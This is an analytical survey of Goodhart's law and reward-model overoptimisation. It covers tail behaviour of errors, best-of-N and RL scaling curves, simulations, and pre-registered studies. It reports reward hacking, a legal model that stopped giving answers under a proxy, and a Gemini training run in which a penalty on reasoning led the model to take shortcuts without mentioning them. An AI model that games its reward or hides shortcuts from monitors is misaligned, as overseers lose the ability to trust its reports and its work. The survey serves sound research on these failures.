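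A worthless paper needs an error of 10 to score 10, and a good one needs an error of 9. With normal error, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a paper that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With exponential error, an error of 10 is 2.7 times rarer, and the ratio is the same at every higher score. With power-law error, it is only 1.5 times rarer, and the ratio approaches 1 as scores rise. An editor who accepts only papers with enormous scores under power-law error is therefore selecting for enormous errors, and does no better than choosing at random.

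An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does under a power law. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how keeping only the candidates with the highest measured scores affects the average value of the goal among them. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this average keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average levels off under exponential error, but under power-law error it rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection.

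A high correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't prevent this. As a rough rule for power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error, a very high score is usually due to a very good candidate, and the measure works well even at the extreme.

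Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for AI systems trained on a learned reward. If the error is light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, stronger optimisation can raise utility without limit. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, selecting for ever higher reward leaves utility no better than it was without selection. The principal misses the whole potential improvement but, despite the paper's title, ends up no worse off than at an average starting point.

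Developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one to limit the effect of errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A model can earn an enormous average reward by giving extremely high-scoring answers a tiny fraction of the time, while its divergence from the original stays close to zero and its true utility barely changes.

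### Errors that depend on the goal

An error can push true utility below the starting average if the error's distribution depends on how good the candidate is. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance for every candidate, but its tail is heavier for worse ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible candidates, and the average true utility of those selected falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

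Dependence can do this even with light tails. *Best-of-N* sampling is a method in which an AI model writes $N$ answers and a reward model, a program trained to score them, picks one. $N$ is a measure of optimisation pressure, and reach depends on which answers the model can write. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and incorrect answers whose scores are both normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, selection helps at small $N$ and fails at large $N$, where the top score almost always belongs to an incorrect answer. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

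$$N = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d/s)^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two average scores and $s$ is the gap between the two standard deviations. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 answers, but at 1.25 it comes at about 3,000. A developer who tested up to 100 answers would see the problem in the first case and miss it in the second.

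In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for normal errors whose spread varies with the true value. As $N$ grows, the true value of the chosen answer approaches the value where the errors are most spread out. If that value is low, best-of-$N$ ends up worse than picking an answer at random.

Dependence between error and utility can limit the gain from selection without eliminating it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They say that selection brings utility back to 0, but the limit should be 1, because selection with normal error still favours the best answers within that range.

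Majka and El-Mhamdi examine a goal and an error that are jointly normal but may be correlated. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$, the goal averages about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for instance, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for every unit added to the threshold. So light tails alone don't guarantee even that the goal moves in the right direction.

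In their heavy-tailed example, bad candidates tend to have large errors, so selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then a stronger sign of a bad candidate.

### The tails of learned reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score random strings of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and also used Starling to score text written by another language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones with modest rewards. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

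Later work has mostly agreed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a truncated normal distribution, even when the rest of the distribution is skewed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

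Zhang and colleagues then made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. When they trained a language model on these rewards with a KL penalty, its answers' ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The change left the ranking of answers intact, so it would not have affected best-of-$N$, which depends only on ranks, as Gui and colleagues point out. The tail of the scores therefore matters more for training than for selection, which depends on how good the top-ranked answers really are.

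Gui and colleagues measured this directly, using answers that could be checked. Their public data covered five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and gave 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. Failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all were in code generation. This is good evidence about selection from a few dozen answers but weak evidence about thousands, because Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until $N$ is around 1,000.

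Harmful errors are still possible. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed error but not proof, and that the errors are probably not independent of true utility. They suspect that this dependence is why earlier experiments found overoptimisation in small reward models. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that search directly for token sequences and find nonsense with abnormally high rewards. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce such text, so an optimiser that can search this way has greater reach than one that only chooses among normal answers.

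### Noise and a missing attribute compared

Omitting an attribute also creates an error, because the proxy then differs from true utility. If true utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$, the error is $-y$. The optimiser increases this error whenever it lowers $y$, so the error depends on what the optimiser does. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are jointly normal across the available options. If each extra unit of $x$ comes with an average loss of more than one unit of $y$, true utility falls on average as the proxy rises, even though the tails are light and $x$ is measured exactly.

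Taking more measurements reduces the noise in a proxy but doesn't add an attribute the proxy leaves out. Averaging the scores of a hundred independent referees would cut ordinary noise to a tenth, but counting a department's papers a hundred times would not measure their significance.

The effect of the optimiser's reach also depends on the proxy's flaw. With independent heavy-tailed noise, extreme selection returns utility to the average of the available candidates, so adding one terrible candidate to a thousand usually makes little difference. If the proxy omits an attribute, the terrible candidate may have the highest proxy score, and the optimiser will then choose it every time. Noise can have the same effect if it is greatest for the worst candidates.

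In both cases the proxy can track true utility well over the ordinary range and fail only at the extreme. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI can't know the tail of the error in advance, because they can't write down the true goal, and conclude that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default. The argument is too strong for tasks with checkable answers, where Gui and colleagues' method can estimate how good the top-ranked answers are, at least up to the size of the sample. For other tasks the tail may well be unknown, but that isn't evidence that it is heavy.

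Maier and colleagues give a more specific reason for pessimism, which is that the error can grow along any dimension the proxy doesn't constrain. This is really an argument about attributes the proxy leaves out, and its strength depends on whether raising the proxy reduces them.

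## What simulations and experiments on AI models have found

Experiments can test whether raising a proxy reduces what it leaves out if researchers can score true utility. In a simulation, they define true utility themselves. Experiments on language models usually rely on a stand-in, such as a larger model or an answer key, and workplace studies have only indirect signs, such as how often someone has to undo work. Almost all of this research varies optimisation pressure or the quality of the proxy, and hardly any varies the optimiser's reach.

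### Simulations with a known true utility

In one small simulation, the true utility function and the proxy were both neural networks, and each state was a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1. Two programmers trained the true utility network on 1,023 random points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could copy them too easily. They then fitted the proxy, a network of the same design, to the true utility of 50 random states.

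Next they drew a million random states and moved each one uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. They compared these optimised states with random states whose proxy scores matched to within 0.01, and averaged the results over ten pairs of networks. At most scores, the optimised states had lower true utility than the random ones.

A state that climbed to a score of 0.8 may still have higher true utility than it had before climbing, because the comparison is with a state that had a score of 0.8 all along. The result does suggest that a high score is less trustworthy when someone has searched for it. But the difference vanished when the programmers picked the best of 100 random states instead of climbing, since a state chosen that way is a typical random state with that score.

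When they fitted the proxy to the slopes of true utility at the sampled states instead of its values, the difference changed sign, and optimised states did better than random ones with the same score. This is probably because climbing follows slopes, so a proxy with accurate slopes leads in the right direction even where its values are wrong. But each state has one value and ten slopes, so the second proxy also had more information about true utility, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The experiment varied the search method and the quality of the proxy, but not the range of possible states. The proxy depended on all ten numbers, so it had no missing attribute.

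Karwowski and colleagues ran a far larger set of simulations, in which an agent moves around a small world and earns reward for the states it enters. The worlds included square grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, and trees or random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions and used the first as true utility. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from accurate to almost unrelated, and trained agents on each at 27 levels of pressure.

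To compare worlds, they scaled true reward so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then measured the *drop*, the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at maximum pressure. An agent whose true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has a drop of 0.2. The 19.3% of experiments with a drop include drops of any size above zero, and the percentage depends on how many poor proxies were included, so it is weak evidence about how often real proxies fail.

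Their explanation is geometric. An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the agent starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction, its true reward also rises, as long as the two directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually it reaches a face and has to move along it, which can lower its true reward. Each new face forces another change of direction and brings another risk of decline.

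Suppose a cleaning robot starts by dividing its time equally between sweeping, mopping and standing idle. A full day of sweeping is worth 1 and a full day of mopping is worth 2, but the proxy swaps these values. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace idling with sweeping. Once no idle time is left, the robot can raise the proxy further only by replacing mopping with sweeping.

| Sweeping | Mopping | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
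|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Everything in this example is linear, but true reward still rises at first because the robot has idle time to use. It then falls back to exactly where it began, so there is no net loss. Since true reward can range from 0 to 2, the drop from the peak is 0.17 on the scale that Karwowski and colleagues use.

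Requiring the robot to spend a third of its time mopping would reduce its reach over mopping to zero and prevent the decline. Karwowski and colleagues varied the optimisation pressure and the angle between the proxy and true reward, and found less decline when the angle was small. They didn't test limits like the mopping requirement.

### Gold reward models

Nobody can write down the true utility of a paragraph of text, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the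 gold score changed.

They measured pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold score, which they set to 0 for the original model, closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$, and

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. This makes it stronger evidence than a curve drawn through existing data.

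The formulas also give the point at which the optimised model becomes worse than the original. For best-of-$n$, this point is at twice the distance at which the gold score peaks, or four times the divergence. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so if the gold score peaks at 100 answers, it would take about 5 million answers to lose the whole gain.

In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. Divergence in these training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run only 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose all its gain. Both figures extrapolate the fitted curves, perhaps too far. Still, they suggest that training for too long is much more likely to cause a net loss than drawing too many samples.

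Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain these curves, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. The cause must be something else, such as errors that depend on how good the answer is, or a quality that the proxy doesn't measure. We can't tell which from the gold score alone. The gold model is also an imperfect model of human judgement.

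Gao and colleagues varied optimisation pressure and proxy quality in their experiments, and divergence does not measure reach. It measures how much the distribution of answers has changed, not how far any quality of the answers has fallen. They warn that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially, while other changes can add divergence without affecting either score. They also found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-$n$, so the same divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

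*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that developers can slow overoptimisation by retraining reward models on new human feedback, but that each retraining helps less than the last.

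The survey concludes that optimisation systematically pushes models towards behaviour the proxy can't detect. The curves are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they show only that an overall score fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence, the improvement in the gold score grew roughly in proportion to

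$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, across proxy sizes and for both best-of-$N$ and a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers.

The theory behind it treats optimisation as a choice among answers whose values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the proportion of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average improvement can't exceed

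$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

When $K$ is large, this ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for a $pM$ of 1,000 and 5.4 for a $pM$ of a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. Allowing more divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds the logarithm.

Beyond that point the formula is flat, and the theory contains no unmeasured attribute that the optimiser could reduce. Aouad and colleagues nevertheless warn that further optimisation could lower true reward. Their experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, varied pressure and proxy quality but not the optimiser's reach.

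### Training, selection and prompts

Developers can raise a model's proxy score by training its weights, selecting among its answers or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. It works through an exact example with five possible answers and two proxies, but contains no new experiments on language models.

| Answer | Probability before optimisation | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
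|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers. Proxy B overrates the worst answer, which is already the most common. Before optimisation, true reward averages 0.31.

When proxy A is used to select the best of several answers, true reward first rises and then falls as the number of answers grows. It is 0.68 with 8 answers, 0.29 with 100 and about 0.10 with 1,000. In Wahi's simplified version of weight training, true reward peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the highest optimisation pressure. With proxy B, both methods reduce true reward from the start.

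Wahi represents the prompt by a single number $t$. Changing $t$ multiplies the probabilities of the five answers by $e^{-t}$, 1, $e^{t}$, $e^{1.5t}$ and $e^{2t}$, then rescales them to add up to 1. A cap limits how far $t$ can be from zero, and the optimiser chooses the value within the cap that gives the best proxy score. Raising the cap therefore gives the optimiser more possible outcomes without making it search any harder, which is the closest any of these studies comes to varying reach. Wahi's largest cap is 2, and the last two rows below extend the calculation beyond it.

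| Cap on $t$ | True reward with proxy A | True reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

A cap protects the principal only if the harm starts above the cap. With proxy A, a cap of 2 leaves the optimiser well above its starting point, while a cap of 5 allows a small net loss. With proxy B, optimisation does harm even under a cap of 1, because the prompt only has to make a common bad answer more common.

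The five answers have no separate attributes, so the cap limits how far the mix of answers can shift, not how far any one quality can fall. A larger shift isn't necessarily more dangerous. In Wahi's example, the proxy overrates one of three equally likely answers. One method can shift the mix by a divergence of 0.280, but only away from the overrated answer. Another can shift it by only 0.013, but towards that answer, and can produce a larger gap between proxy and true reward (0.40 against 0.33).

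Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations, as judged by another AI model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt raised this proxy score by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, the underlying task, did not change.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. They measured true utility by checking the model's answers to 320 yes-or-no questions against an answer key. Accuracy fell from 50.0%, about what guessing would achieve, to 7.2%.

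The main reason is that the model mostly stopped giving answers. It was instructed to end each response with a line stating yes or no, but the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the 35 or so questions it still answered, it got 65.7% right, compared with 55.6% before training. On a smaller set of questions, however, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 54.2% to one out of five. It is therefore unclear whether its legal reasoning got better or worse.

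The experiment fits the exchange argument unusually well. The scarce resource was space, since responses were limited to 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, leaving little or no room for the answer line at the end.

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under a proxy like theirs. Their proof assumes that adding an answer doesn't affect citations, jargon or length. On that assumption, a long essay scores the same with or without an answer, so the proxy gives the model no reason to leave the answer out. The token limit creates that reason, because an answer uses tokens that could go to the essay.

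The model might well have kept answering if it had had room for both 308 words and an answer. Sahoo and Shenk suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit to show whether it had learnt to avoid giving a definite answer or was merely running out of space.

The study found no early gain in accuracy. On 84 test questions, accuracy was 50.0% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. In the gold-model experiments, the proxies had been trained to predict the gold score, so the two rose together at first, but the legal proxy had not been trained to predict correct answers. The study used one model and one training run, and varied only optimisation pressure, through the length of training.

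### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A proxy can also degrade the evidence that people use to monitor a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about the ones it took.

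According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

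The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the total, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary is therefore much larger than the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. Someone monitoring the vocabulary would have seen an improvement while more shortcuts went unmentioned.

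In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Whether the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts is less clear, since the quoted comparison covers only the mentions. Google's run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The comparison changed whether the proxy depended on the reasoning but did not change the model's reach.

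### A company that doubled its output

Pressure to raise a crude proxy doesn't always do visible damage. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company had accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

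Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. Very little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The obvious ways to inflate the count don't explain the increase. Pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, nor did the rate of fixes after merging.

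The AI tools probably explain much of this, because they increased developers' capacity just as the order gave them a reason to raise the count. A university department with twice as many staff could likewise publish more papers without making any of them less significant. He and colleagues therefore can't isolate the effect of pressure, and they don't try to estimate the order's effect separately. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

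Code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it is merged, suffered in ways that the count of merged pull requests did not measure. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Whether the company lost anything of value depends partly on what review was for. If it was only meant to catch serious mistakes, the steady reversal rate is reassuring, although twice the output at the same rate still means about twice as many reversals. But review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a loss of that knowledge might take years to show up and could be entirely absent from the reversal rate. He and colleagues had no direct measure of true utility, so their study supports a large gain in output but leaves any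 accompanying loss unmeasured.

### How common are the different curves?

The pattern with the most support is that true reward rises at first, then peaks and declines as optimisation of the proxy continues. Gao and colleagues found this with two optimisation methods and proxies of many sizes, and later work found it in training without a reward model. In these experiments, another AI model stood in for the principal. Karwowski and colleagues could measure true reward exactly, and they found a decline from the peak in about a fifth of cases.

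Optimising a proxy produces an early gain only if raising the measured attributes is useful at first. The robot improved initially because sweeping was better than standing idle. Extra citations and jargon did not improve a legal model's accuracy, which was already falling at the earliest checkpoints. There is much less experimental evidence for immediate decline than for an early gain followed by a decline, since Sahoo and Shenk ran only one training run and Wahi's result is a calculation. Immediate decline may be rare in published experiments only because researchers tend to start with proxies that look promising.

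About four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no decline, even at maximum pressure. This is better evidence of safety than a curve that is still rising when an experiment stops, such as the software company's output. Wahi also cites a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can fall before it improves, but none of the experiments described here found this.

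There is less evidence of a net loss than of a decline, partly because Karwowski and colleagues measured only the drop from the peak. The clearest case of a net loss is the legal model, whose accuracy ended far below where it started.

No experiment on an actual language model held optimisation pressure constant while varying how far an unmeasured attribute could fall. Wahi's cap comes closest, but it applies to five invented answers. The claim that the loss grows with the optimiser's reach therefore still rests mainly on mathematics.

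## Pre-registered tests of the effect of reach

As of early December 2026, no published pre-registered study appears to vary how far an optimiser can lower an unmeasured attribute. *Pre-registration* means publicly committing to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting its data. The nearest studies test whether raising a score breaks requirements that don't count towards it, or what happens when an optimiser gains an extra way to earn reward. Many of their predictions failed, so predictions about a direct test of reach might well fail too.

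Pre-registration became common in psychology and economics after many published results failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. One likely cause is that researchers could decide after seeing the data whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which outcome to report.

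Someone who writes a simulation has even more freedom, because they also choose the true utility function. In the reservoir example with dry fields, a run under logarithmic utility shows a gain if it stops early and a loss if it stops late. Under linear utility it would show no change, and under convex utility the pattern would reverse. By publishing just one of these runs, they could support almost any view of proxies without making a false statement.

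Experiments on AI models have the same problem. Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a later estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Vaccaro also quotes an objection from Horton and colleagues (2023), who saw little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying settings until one works, and that publishing the code doesn't reveal the settings the researchers dropped. The objection is reasonable for simulations whose results follow directly from their formulas, since any reader can change a setting and recalculate. Vaccaro's reply is more convincing when the optimiser is a learning system whose behaviour nobody can work out beforehand.

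Researchers using Vaccaro's pre-registration template list exact model versions, full prompts, rules for excluding failed responses, and a history of the prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. Without that history, they could try many setups and then register only the one that worked. They may still register a range of settings if they report every result.

### Requirements that don't count towards the score

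The closest existing test is of prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a language model's instructions to raise a score. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on three tasks. In the most revealing task, the model had to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs, and the proxy was the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

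The starting prompt also told the model to reply in a fixed machine-readable format, cite its sources, keep answers to 20 words and admit when the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. None of these requirements affected the score. Han and Kim checked each one with code, and ran the starting prompt twice to see how often violations appeared by chance (at most 0.7% of the time).

They predicted that each optimiser would cause more violations than it repaired on at least one unscored requirement. By their registered criterion, all three did. But responses could be no longer than 200 tokens, and the results looked very different when Han and Kim later tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024:

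| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers, 200 tokens | 19% | 54% | 41% | 52% |
| Net change in citation violations, 200 tokens | – | +22 points | +42 points | +11 points |
| Exact answers, 1,024 tokens | 19% | 62% | 64% | 55% |
| Net change in citation violations, 1,024 tokens | – | −4 points | −3 points | −2 points |

The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and under the tighter limit it often ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. Under the registered rules, a missing answer counted as a violation of every content requirement, including citations. All 1,629 unusable responses in the study were exactly 200 tokens long.

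This fits the exchange argument only in part. The damage depended on a scarce resource, but the optimisers weren't trading citations for exact answers, because a response that ran out of space had neither. They gained because reasoning improved the answers that still fitted. Relaxing the limit therefore both raised the proxy and removed the extra citation violations. The comparison varied the total amount of the resource, not how far the optimiser could lower any one attribute.

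One problem remained at 1,024 tokens. After optimisation, between 26% and 62% of responses began with reasoning, compared with 3% before, although the prompt asked for only the formatted answer. This would affect a program that can't skip the extra text.

Han and Kim had also suspected that violations would occur mainly where an optimiser had deleted the relevant instruction, but the instruction's key phrase remained in 61 of 63 cases. Their prediction that simple filters would halve new violations with almost no loss of accuracy also failed. They registered the plan as a dated version in their own code repository, which is weaker proof of when it was written than an entry in an outside registry.

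### Eighteen predictions about worst-group accuracy

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026), another study of prompt optimisation, shows how easily chance can look like an effect. It studied prompts for classifying text, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. A prompt's score was its lowest accuracy on any group, such as comments in one language or comments that mention one religion. Of the 18 predictions registered across five follow-up studies, five held, four held in part and nine failed.

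Some predictions failed because they were wrong about the data. Marchenko and Somov expected the worst group to change under at least 8 of 22 optimised prompts on one benchmark, but it changed under none. Others failed because the registered criterion was flawed. They predicted that making a prompt stricter or more lenient would gain less than 1.5 points, but the comparison they registered accidentally included the optimised prompts and showed a gain of 3.8 points. Without those prompts, the gain was 1.2 points.

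Their main prediction for multilingual comments was that the best gain would be no more than 3.1 points, which they had set in advance as the most that chance could plausibly produce. The best gain was 3.4, so they counted the prediction as wrong, although it would have held under a limit of 4.4 recalculated from the optimised prompts. The original limit was probably too low because optimised prompts disagree with the starting prompt about twice as often as simple edits do, which makes their measured gains noisier.

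So the nine failures out of 18 show that setting a good criterion in advance is hard, even for people who have already worked extensively with the same measurements. They don't mean that the researchers were wrong about prompts half the time.

The study did not vary reach, but its analysis of chance applies to any test that does. On one benchmark, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, but the best of 36 would gain 2.7 on average by chance if none were better than the starting prompt. A researcher who checked dozens of unmeasured attributes and reported the one that fell furthest would also find a loss even if the optimiser had harmed nothing, so the plan should name the attribute.

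### Giving an agent one more action

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, came closer to varying reach by giving some learning agents an extra action. Each agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. An agent could earn at most 0.75 in total from relief per attempt. The extra action reset all three needs at once.

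Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with only 2 of 80 with it. Yet on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, reaching the goal could earn more than any attempt that failed to reach it. The best strategy found used the reset once or twice and still solved the task, so a prediction based on the highest available reward would have missed the harm. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, perhaps because using the reset now and then already earned most of the 0.75.

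Penalising the agent 0.1 for each reset restored task performance in all 20 runs. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would recover. Across the project, 14 of 23 registered hypotheses held.

The extra action let the agent produce states it otherwise couldn't, but it didn't let the agent trade away an unmeasured attribute, because solving the task was part of the reward. The evidence is also weaker because Metoyer reports the registration dates without outside confirmation and calculated what the best strategies would earn on the 200 layouts only after the experiments. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a learning system will do what would maximise its reward.

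In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Before 16 training runs, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a simple measurement to predict whether the model would stop reward hacking, and 13 of the predictions held. But a separate set of registered predictions, based on simulating a frozen state of training, failed when the researchers tested them in a live run.

### A design for testing reach

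A direct test could return to the reservoir. The manager maximises the water that reaches the fields, and a valve guarantees the taps a minimum supply. If the fields start with 0.5 units and the taps with 1.5, a guarantee of 1 unit gives the manager a reach of 0.5, and a guarantee of 0.1 gives it a reach of 1.4. For a manager who uses its full reach, the isoelastic formula predicts these changes in true utility:

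| Utility | Reach 0.5 | Reach 1 | Reach 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex ($e = -1$) | −0.25 | 0 | +0.56 |
| Linear ($e = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concave ($e = 0.5$) | +0.14 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Concave ($e = 1$) | +0.29 | 0 | −1.37 |
| Concave ($e = 2$) | +0.67 | 0 | −7.86 |

In all three concave cases, true utility peaks at a reach of 0.5 and returns to its starting value at 1. Stronger curvature makes the gain and the later loss larger but does not move either point. The linear and convex cases are controls. If the town lost utility in the linear case, the cause would be something other than diminishing returns, such as water leaking during the transfer.

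The test should also vary the starting balance, because reach alone doesn't determine the loss. If the fields start with 1.5 units and the taps with 0.5, a reach of 0.4 lowers logarithmic utility by 1.37. A reach of 1.4 causes the same loss when the fields start dry.

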